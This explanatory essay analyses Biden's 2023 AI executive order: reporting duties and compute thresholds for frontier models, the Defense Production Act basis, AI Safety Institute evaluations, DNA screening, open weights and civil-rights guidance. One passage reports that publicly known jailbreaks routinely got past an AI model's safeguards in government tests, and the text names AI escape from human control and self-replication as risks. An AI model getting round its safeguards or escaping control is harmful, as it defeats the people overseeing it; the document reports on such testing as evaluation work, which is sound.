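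The claim that RAND took part in the drafting rests on Politico's reporting. The claim that its donors thereby obtained provisions they wanted is an inference, and much of the frontier-risk half has other explanations. The companies' published commitments already included all four subjects on Biden's interim testing list, and in 2020 Buchanan had publicly argued for focusing on computing power. If RAND's influence was large, it more likely affected the parts with no counterpart in the commitments, such as reports on planned training and on large computing clusters.

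### Why one document?

Congress's failure to legislate explains why Biden used an executive order. Harris called for legislation in London, and Buchanan said in June 2024 that the administration was making full use of its executive powers but would need Congress "at some point". Congress's failure does not explain why Biden used only one order, since he could have signed one on dangerous models and another on discrimination. He had already dealt with racial equity in a separate order, and he left military and intelligence uses of AI to a later memorandum.

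The drafting process is a better explanation for the single document. The May meeting included Biden's top advisers on national security, domestic policy and the economy. The Cabinet discussed AI twice, and Reed was coordinating from the chief of staff's office, which handles issues from every department. A process like this tends to produce a long list of topics, which would also explain the sections on immigration, workers and competition that belong to neither agenda. Speed probably mattered too, since preparing one order is usually quicker than preparing several. Buchanan recalled that Biden and his senior staff had insisted early on that they could not work at the government's normal pace.

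The day after the signing, Politico offered a more political explanation. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), it suggested that the White House had used the order's scale to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions", some of them influential among Democrats. The administration did court both sides. Harris met civil-rights, labor and consumer leaders in the same month that the companies announced their commitments, and Obama spoke to both industry and advocates. However, the administration would have held the same meetings if it had simply wanted good advice. The coalition explanation is reasonable, but it is a reporter's interpretation of the result, and neither an official nor a drafting record confirms it.

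From at least May 2023, well before the order was issued, officials repeatedly described the two kinds of risk as part of one problem. Their public statements don't prove that they believed this privately. The companies' commitments are stronger evidence, because the White House negotiated one set of tests for both bioweapons and bias. But Biden's drafters relied on separate legal powers and separate offices for the binding rules, and the shared testing program did not survive.

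## What did companies training the largest models have to report?

Under section 4.2 of the order, companies had to tell the Commerce Department which very large models they were training or planned to train, how they protected those models from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster (a set of linked machines that can work together on one training run) had to report the cluster too. Commerce began collecting this information in January 2024, but it never finished the regulation that would have required regular reports.

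### What the reports had to cover

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. The order's definition of such a model introduces mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control with the words "such as", so a model that posed other serious risks could also qualify.

According to the text in the Federal Register, companies had to report on three subjects:

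- any current or planned training, including how the company guarded the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards that improved those results

The weights matter because anyone who steals them gets the whole model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

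Companies were eventually supposed to report test results based on guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, they had to report results on a list of topics that was narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The list left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it included self-replication but not deception.

The duty to report computing clusters was broader than the duty to report models, because it applied to individuals and organizations of any kind as well as companies. They had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and computing power. A cloud company that rented out machines but never trained its own models would still have to report. Commerce could also use these disclosures to check the reports on models. If a company disclosed a huge cluster but no training plans, Commerce would have a reason to ask what the cluster was for.

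All of these duties were limited to disclosure. A company that reported a planned training run could start it the next day. If its tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it had to tell the government but could still release the model. Biden didn't set a standard that models had to meet in these tests, and he gave Commerce no power under section 4.2(a) to license, delay or block a model. He also didn't tell Commerce what to do if a report was alarming. Commerce later relied on export-control law when, in June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

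### The thresholds, with a worked example

Biden told Commerce to decide which models and clusters the duty covered, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the criteria regularly. Until Commerce did so, three interim thresholds applied:

- for any model, more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, more than 10^23 operations
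- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in a single data center and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second

A company can estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

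Suppose a company trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the general threshold, so the company would not have to report the model. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 41 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. If the company counted each paired multiplication and addition as one operation, its total would fall by half. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce told companies to count the pair as two.

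The cluster threshold covered clusters that could train a model above the general reporting threshold within roughly a month. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, partly because machines spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days.

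The reporting threshold for computing clusters was poorly matched to the one for biological models. At 40% of full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^23 operations, the biological threshold, in about 42 minutes, and a cluster with a hundredth of its capacity would need less than three days. Many organizations could therefore have trained a reportable biological model on machines that they did not have to report, though they would still have had to report the model itself.

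### Is compute a good trigger?

Biden's order defined the models by what they could do, but its interim thresholds were based on how much computing was used to train them. The main argument for using compute is that a company can do the multiplication above while it is still planning a model. Scaling laws also give some reason to expect that more compute will produce a more capable model. A high threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford enough computing to cross it.

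The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy group, opposed this approach. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that some high-compute models might be nearly harmless, while a model trained with less compute could perform better and be more dangerous. The group wanted thresholds based on performance, which the government would revise as the technology changed. It also pointed out that draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, recommended that developers assess risk based on a model's capabilities.

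The 405-billion-parameter example illustrates the group's concern. Even if the developer's own tests showed that the model gave real help with a biological weapon, the interim threshold would not require a report. That is a serious gap in a rule meant to warn the government about such models.

However, a performance threshold could not have replaced the compute threshold for training plans, because a model's performance can't be measured before it is trained. It could also give companies a reason to avoid tests that might trigger the duty to report. Using both thresholds would probably have worked better than using compute alone. Companies would have reported training plans above the compute threshold, and smaller models would have been added based on their test results.

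A fixed threshold also goes out of date, because more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper and some capable models fall below it as training methods improve. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes only 3 × 10^25, and its developer no longer has to report. Training compute also excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. That omission became more important once developers began to improve results by letting models work longer on each problem, as OpenAI did with its o1 model in September 2024.

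That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of the reports, wrote that the threshold of 10^26 training operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This could not stay true for long, because a cluster ten times as fast as the reporting threshold for clusters could perform that many operations in under three days, even at 40% of full speed.

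BIS expected to update the thresholds and said that doing so might limit the number of companies affected. But raising the thresholds to keep that number small makes sense only if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced at the time. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon in 2024, a model with the same ability won't be safer in 2027 just because larger ones exist.

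The Center for Data Innovation also worried that informal groups of contributors to open-source projects may not know who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. This was a small problem at 10^26 operations, because such groups could rarely afford that much computing. Possession would be unclear mainly when a large company published its weights, because anyone could then have a copy.

Despite these criticisms, the EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, set ten times lower than the order's, and the Biden administration later used one in export controls on model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes compute in both the order and the export rule as a proxy for a model's capabilities.

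### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Biden based the reporting requirement on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555(a)). It lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

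The wording is broad, but the information has to serve the purposes of the DPA. The government therefore needed to connect AI safety tests to the country's industrial readiness.

Critics said there was no real connection between the AI companies and national defense. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing munitions in wartime. He said the country was not at war and the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that AI was "not tanks and missiles" but belonged with modern technologies such as semiconductors, satellites and drones.

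The libertarian group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which recounts the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), was not satisfied with her answer. It argued that the DPA exists to increase production when critical defense goods are scarce, but that AI was not scarce and the reports would not produce more of it. Raimondo had also suggested that Commerce was using the DPA because Congress had not given it newer tools, and the group replied that only Congress could supply the missing authority.

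Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, thought the critics had a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) notes that Congress has widened the DPA's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the DPA outside military production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

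Bullock also notes that BIS had normally used section 705 for one-off surveys that ended in a written assessment of an industry, including one on AI in 1994. Under Biden's order, companies would instead have to keep reporting indefinitely, and BIS could change its questions as AI changed. Bullock found nothing in the Act that prohibits continuous surveys. President George H. W. Bush, however, had objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies when he signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992.

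Obernolte's argument about wartime is hard to reconcile with this history. The point about scarcity is better, but it applies more naturally to the DPA's powers over production than to its power to gather information, because the government may need to study an industry before it knows whether anything is scarce.

BIS gave its own answer in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It started from the claim that the defense industry would need to build dual-use foundation models into its products. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve maneuverability and accuracy, and makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise. BIS then gave four reasons for wanting the reports:

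- It needed to know how many companies were developing such models, so that the government could decide whether to stimulate more development.
- It needed safety and reliability results, because an unpredictable model in military equipment could cause fatal accidents.
- It needed details of cybersecurity, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on.
- It needed to know about dangerous capabilities, because adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

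In its first three reasons, BIS treats AI models as defense supplies, which fits the DPA fairly well. In the fourth, it treats them as a threat. BIS tied this reason to industrial readiness by saying that the reports would help show whether the government had to invest in the defense industry to counteract the danger. BIS had to rely on this looser link to justify the requirement most central to the order's frontier-risk agenda, that companies report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

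A post on Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, suggested that BIS's emphasis on national security "may have a practical basis", since its power to survey companies came from the DPA. The post also told contractors that the government might use the answers to find models secure enough for defense work.

No court decided who was right. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the reporting duty could bring a challenge, and none of the leading developers seemed interested. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) describes a suit by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, but it sought only government records about the decision to invoke emergency powers, under the Freedom of Information Act.

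### The survey of January 2024

The group filed its suit on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. That same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies that it believed were building a potential dual-use foundation model or had plans for one. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called it a "pilot survey". Major AI developers and providers of computing power had responded by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

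The public knows very little about what the companies reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It does not name a company or a model, or describe any results. The release is good evidence that companies answered the survey, but not that their answers were thorough or that the government learned anything new.

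The secrecy came from section 705 of the DPA, which prohibits the government from publishing confidential business information from these surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Companies had good reason to want this protection, since their training plans would be valuable to competitors, but it left outsiders unable to judge whether the reporting system worked. Outsiders had a similar problem in 2026 with the Trump administration's voluntary framework for disclosure and pre-release review. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had to request the framework's text in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

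The little that Commerce published does not make clear which models the reported test results covered. If virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations in September 2024, companies most likely reported on models below that threshold or on ones they had not yet released.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

Biden had ordered "ongoing" reporting, which required more than a single survey, so in September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports. A company would have to email BIS if it had a training run or cluster above the thresholds under way or planned for the next six months. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October.

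BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to disclose would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. Bullock notes that companies that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

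The proposal kept the general threshold for models but changed much of the rest:

| | Interim threshold in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Most models** | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| **Models trained mainly on biological sequences** | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster speed** | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
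| **Cluster network** | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| **Cluster location** | A single data center | No such condition |

"Sparsity" is a hardware shortcut that skips some calculations involving zeros, and chipmakers can advertise much higher speeds by including it. The new network condition would exclude clusters with slower connections. Dropping the location condition could bring in more clusters, because a company could no longer avoid reporting just by spreading a well-connected cluster across several sites.

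BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is strangely wide for an office that had already surveyed the industry, though BIS may have been protecting confidential answers. It expected the companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, which is not much for a business that can afford such a large training run.

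The burden on companies would have depended on what BIS asked. Bullock described the rule as requiring little more than "an e-mail or two" from them every few months, but he also pointed out that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects. BIS could have asked for almost anything related to a model's safety or to national security. This flexibility would have helped BIS keep up with new risks, but it is also why companies wanted limits.

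In their public comments, the leading developers accepted the basic idea of reporting but asked for changes. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted BIS to keep the reports confidential and exempt them from public-records requests. It also asked whether a company would have to report the same computing cluster every quarter.

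The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It said AI was not an emergency and that "ongoing and indefinite" reporting would discourage innovation and put trade secrets at risk.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. BIS had not done so when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

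The revocation did not automatically cancel the proposal, which BIS had based on the DPA as well as the order. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced a list of rules that BIS was still working on under Trump, with the reporting rule at the "final rule stage". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of a later agenda, lists pending, completed and withdrawn rules but not the reporting rule. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission proves little. Commerce never finalized the rule but does not appear to have formally withdrawn it.

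## What else did the order do about dangerous capabilities?

Apart from company reporting, Biden's measures on dangerous AI capabilities led to a testing institute, voluntary guidance, several reports and another regulation that Commerce never finished. None of these had imposed binding rules on AI developers by the time Trump revoked the order.

### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while in Britain for the AI safety summit. Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

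The order never mentions the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, although Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) counts it among the responsibilities the order lists. Biden assigned testing and guidance to NIST, and Commerce then set up the institute inside NIST to do much of that work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, published on the day of the signing, describes NIST's new tasks without mentioning an institute. Because the order had not created the institute, revoking the order did not abolish it. Congress had not created it either, so Trump's commerce secretary was able to rename it and change its work in 2025.

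NIST does not regulate AI companies, and the institute could not demand a model for testing or stop a company from releasing one.

The US AI Safety Institute also had little money. In January 2024, two Democratic and two Republican senators asked for $10 million to establish it, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress instead cut NIST's research funding from $890 million to $857 million. NIST planned to use up to $10 million, about 1.2% of the reduced sum, to launch the institute, according to Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024). The British institute had grown out of a taskforce that started with £100 million.

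For 2025, the administration requested $50 million for the institute and NIST's other work under the order. More than 80 organizations, companies and universities backed the request in a letter announced by the Federation of American Scientists (2024). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, made the case to Congress in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, where she also said that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. She said that without more money it would be "very, very tough moving forward" (Axios, *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies*, 2024). Congress had not approved the increase when Trump took office.

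On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The government could compel a company to report its own test results but needed the company's consent to run tests itself.

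### What the institute's tests found

The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations before Trump took office, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Staff from both institutes tested each model before its release and shared their findings with its developer. The institutes published the Sonnet evaluation four weeks after the model's release and the o1 evaluation 13 days after.

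Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a program that takes a series of steps toward a goal. The testers gave it a task and some software tools. It proposed a command, the testers' system ran the command in a sealed-off environment and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. The testers ran other recent models through the same tasks for comparison. These are the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

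| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

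In the third row, 100% means matching the best improvement that humans had achieved. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

Neither model was clearly far ahead of those already on sale. The main exception was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had. The scores were also not very stable. Upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% at improving machine-learning models in November, but in December, when it was one of the comparison models for o1, the best of them averaged only 49%. Either the testers had changed something or the results varied a good deal between runs, so small gaps between models mean little.

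The biology results were more worrying. The American institute gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and it scored far below human experts on most kinds of question. But when the testers added bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. A test of a model alone can therefore underestimate what a person could do with the model and ordinary scientific tools. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

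Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and the British testers could also routinely get past the safeguards. The o1 evaluation did not include a safeguards test.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was safe to release. They had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so a determined user might get the model to do more. OpenAI confirmed the o1 tests in its own safety report but left out the results.

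None of the published tests measured bias, even though Akin Gump's summary of the launch lists "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" among the institute's purposes. As with the companies' voluntary commitments, the announced program covered both of the order's agendas, but officials first carried out only the frontier-risk part. Biden's October 2024 national-security memorandum pushed the institute further toward frontier-risk work by making it the center of the government's testing of advanced models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

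### NIST's guidance

In section 4.1 of the order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on developing and testing AI safely. NIST released its companion to the *AI Risk Management Framework* on the last day, 26 July 2024 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024). The companion applies the framework to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and is also voluntary.

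NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is one of the few documents produced under the order that cover both weapons and bias. It lists twelve risks alphabetically, without ranking them by importance. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first, and "harmful bias or homogenization" comes sixth. NIST then recommends actions for organizations and labels each with the risks it addresses.

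NIST labels some actions as addressing both bias and weapons risks, such as independent evaluations whose type and rigor match the risks, and consultation with "stakeholder communities" to identify unacceptable uses. Other actions have only one of these labels. Planning tests for highly capable models before anyone builds them is labeled for weapons and cyberattacks. Providing time and money for outreach to affected people, and for ways to seek redress, is labeled for bias among other risks, but not for weapons. A company could use one management process for both kinds of risk, but it would still need different tests and experts for each.

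The evidence for the two entries also differed. On bias, NIST cited image generators that underrepresented women and racial minorities when asked for pictures of judges or chief executives. On weapons, it wrote that AI might help attackers "in the future" and that recent studies had found chatbots gave minimal help beyond a search engine. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so it included no entry for escape from human control, one of the three dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

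Biden's order also called for red-teaming guidelines that companies would eventually follow in their reports. The AI Safety Institute published a draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The drafts concentrated on deliberate misuse, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, so even a final version would probably not have restored bias as a topic in the companies' reports.

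### Biological and chemical threats

Section 4.4 was mostly about biological weapons. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate the models involved. In its report, completed in April 2024, the department warned that AI could lower the barriers to planning such attacks and that existing biological and chemical security rules had gaps.

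Biden also had the Defense Department commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science. They published it in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, and concluded that AI tools could already design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus. But six months later, researchers reported using AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

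The most practical measure in section 4.4 concerned synthetic DNA. Researchers can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the matching DNA by mail. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still need the physical DNA, so the companies that make it are a useful place to check for misuse. They can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

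Biden could not order private companies to screen purchases of synthetic DNA, so he relied on federal research money. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework within 180 days. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP published the framework in April 2024. Suppliers following it were to check stretches of 200 DNA letters at first and 50 from October 2026, since a buyer might otherwise order a dangerous gene in short pieces.

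The framework was guidance for suppliers, but anyone spending a federal grant would have had to buy from a supplier that followed it. Privately funded buyers were not covered and could go to a supplier that did no screening. Comparing sequences against a database might also miss a harmful protein designed by an AI tool, because its gene could look unlike anything in the database. The purchasing condition was due to start on 26 April 2025. In May, Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

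### Foreign customers of cloud companies

A foreign developer can train a large model by renting computing power from an American cloud company. In sections 4.2(c) to (e) of the order, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to pass on reports of large training runs and verify their customers' identities, recording details such as names, means of payment and internet addresses.

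The legal basis for the cloud rule was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama declared one over cyberattacks in 2015. Trump extended it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, with an order telling Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The cloud rule had a stronger legal basis than the company reports did under the Defense Production Act, because the emergency already covered foreign hackers.

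Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 that combined Trump's customer checks with Biden's training reports. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, cloud companies would report a customer's model if its training exceeded the order's general compute threshold and used a cluster above the order's speed threshold. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer renting that much computing power, but it might not know what the customer was computing, and a customer could split the work among several providers.

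Commerce had not finalized the rule by January 2025, so it never took effect. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect training reports but left Trump's earlier instruction on customer checks in place.

### Critical infrastructure

Under section 4.3, agencies assessed how AI could make systems such as power grids and water supplies more vulnerable. In March 2024, the Treasury published a report on AI and cybersecurity in banking. Homeland Security set up an advisory board and, in April, issued safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Biden wanted officials to take steps toward making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory, but no general mandate had followed when he left office.

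### Models with openly published weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, which helps researchers and small firms but also lets users remove the safeguards. In section 4.6, Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office in the Commerce Department, to consult the public and recommend a policy, without taking a side himself.

NTIA received hundreds of comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. It recommended against restricting open weights because the evidence did not yet justify doing so, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence on the risks, assess it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the danger grew. It also argued that officials should look at "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other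 existing technology.

That is a sensible way to avoid blaming open models for information that is already in a library. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so monitoring helps only if officials notice a dangerous capability before a company publishes the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 a week before NTIA's report came out, and even the largest version used too little training compute to trigger the order's reporting requirement.

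## What did the order do about discrimination and civil rights?

In section 7 of the order, Biden told federal agencies to apply existing civil-rights law to AI, without creating new duties for private companies. Agencies responded mainly by explaining what that law meant for software. These were the main results, including one from section 8:

| Subject | What agencies issued | Did it bind anyone? |
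|---|---|---|
| AI in criminal justice | Justice Department report, 3 December 2024 | No |
| Benefits that states run with health-department money | Plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), 29 April 2024 | No |
| Food benefits that states run | Framework from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), 29 April 2024 | Only where it restated program rules |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Labor Department guide, 29 April 2024 | Only where it restated existing law |
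| Tenant screening and housing advertisements | Two documents from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), released 2 May 2024 | Only where they restated existing law |
| AI in health and human services | HHS strategic plan, January 2025 | No |

### Police, courts and prisons

Many agencies enforce civil-rights law. HUD, for example, handles housing complaints, while the Labor Department checks federal contractors. So Biden began section 7.1 by giving the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil-rights offices to coordinate their work. Ten agencies signed a joint statement against unlawful bias in automated systems, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OFCCP Issues Workplace AI Guidance for Federal Contractors and Subcontractors*. Kristen Clarke, who led the division, said the government was ready to hold companies accountable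 if they failed to address discriminatory results (Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights* (2024)).

Biden also gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in criminal justice. The Department of Justice sent Biden a short version on the day of the deadline and the full report five weeks later. The full report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), covers facial recognition, forensic analysis, the risk scores that courts use, and "predictive policing", which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

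The main risk the report identifies in predictive policing is a feedback loop. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol the first one more and so record twice as many offenses there. A model trained on those records will lead police to send still more officers to the first neighborhood. They will record more offenses, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the forecast. Police records are also incomplete, since victims reported only 41.5% of violent crimes in 2022.

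The department suggested weakening the loop by filtering out data that result from the model's own earlier predictions. It also questioned whether police need complicated software. In a 2016 forecasting contest using data from Portland, Oregon, simple models were about as accurate as sophisticated ones, and they are easier to explain to the public. The department said an AI system's output should never be the only basis for decisions as serious as an arrest or the length of a sentence.

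Police departments could ignore all of this, because a disclaimer on the last page says the recommendations do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency".

The main criticism of section 7 is that Biden ordered a study of police AI and set few limits on the technology. Civil-rights groups had asked for binding rules with no exemption for law enforcement, but section 7.1 does not ban or restrict any tool. In section 7.2(a), Biden told agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent AI discrimination in federal programs and benefits, but he exempted their civil and criminal enforcement work. The subject was not new, as the report quotes a 2016 White House warning that criminal-justice data is "notoriously poor".

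The administration's first answer, given in the report, was that law enforcement requires "a balancing of equities", for example between public access to information and the protection of sensitive police methods. Its better answer was that binding limits on federal police were coming through section 10 and OMB's 2024 memo. In its compliance plan for that memo, the Department of Justice said that it had issued an interim policy on facial recognition in December 2023 and was working on a final one.

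That answer holds for federal agents, but state and local forces do most American policing, and they don't take orders from the president. Biden could have tried to attach conditions to federal police grants, as he did to research grants over synthetic DNA. He didn't, and he would probably have faced lawsuits if he had. I think the critics are right about what the order did on local policing, though they may overestimate what a president can do alone.

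### Public benefits

States run many benefit programs with federal money, and some use software to decide who qualifies. In section 7.2(b), Biden told HHS and USDA to address this use of software. USDA's part covers 16 nutrition programs that reach one in four Americans each year.

Both departments took the category of rights-impacting AI from the 2024 memo and read it broadly. It includes tools that only recommend a decision for a caseworker to approve, as well as tools that make the decision themselves, because human review can be a formality. HHS (2024) warned about "automation bias", in which staff stop thinking critically about a system's output, and gave the example of an office that makes its employees work too fast to review the output properly.

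HHS wrote that its recommendations "are not mandatory", and promised to spend the next year helping states that wanted to follow them. USDA (2024) went a little further. States had to notify the department or get its approval for sensitive uses of AI wherever program rules already required this, and USDA told its program offices to seek wider requirements through later rules or guidance.

The USDA framework also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. It would not cover a program that cancels a family's food benefits whenever two databases disagree, although a mistaken cancellation would hurt the family just as much as one made by a machine-learning model. USDA "strongly encouraged" states to check such programs too.

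### Hiring by federal contractors

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) polices discrimination by federal contractors. Kelley and Wang report in *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order WHD and OFCCP Guidance Issued* that the office published its AI guide six months early, on the same day as a Labor Department bulletin on AI and wage law.

OFCCP's *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors* separates legal duties from "promising practices". Contractors must keep records of the criteria they use to search résumés, answer OFCCP's questions about their AI systems, and accommodate applicants with disabilities. They can't pass these duties to their software vendors.

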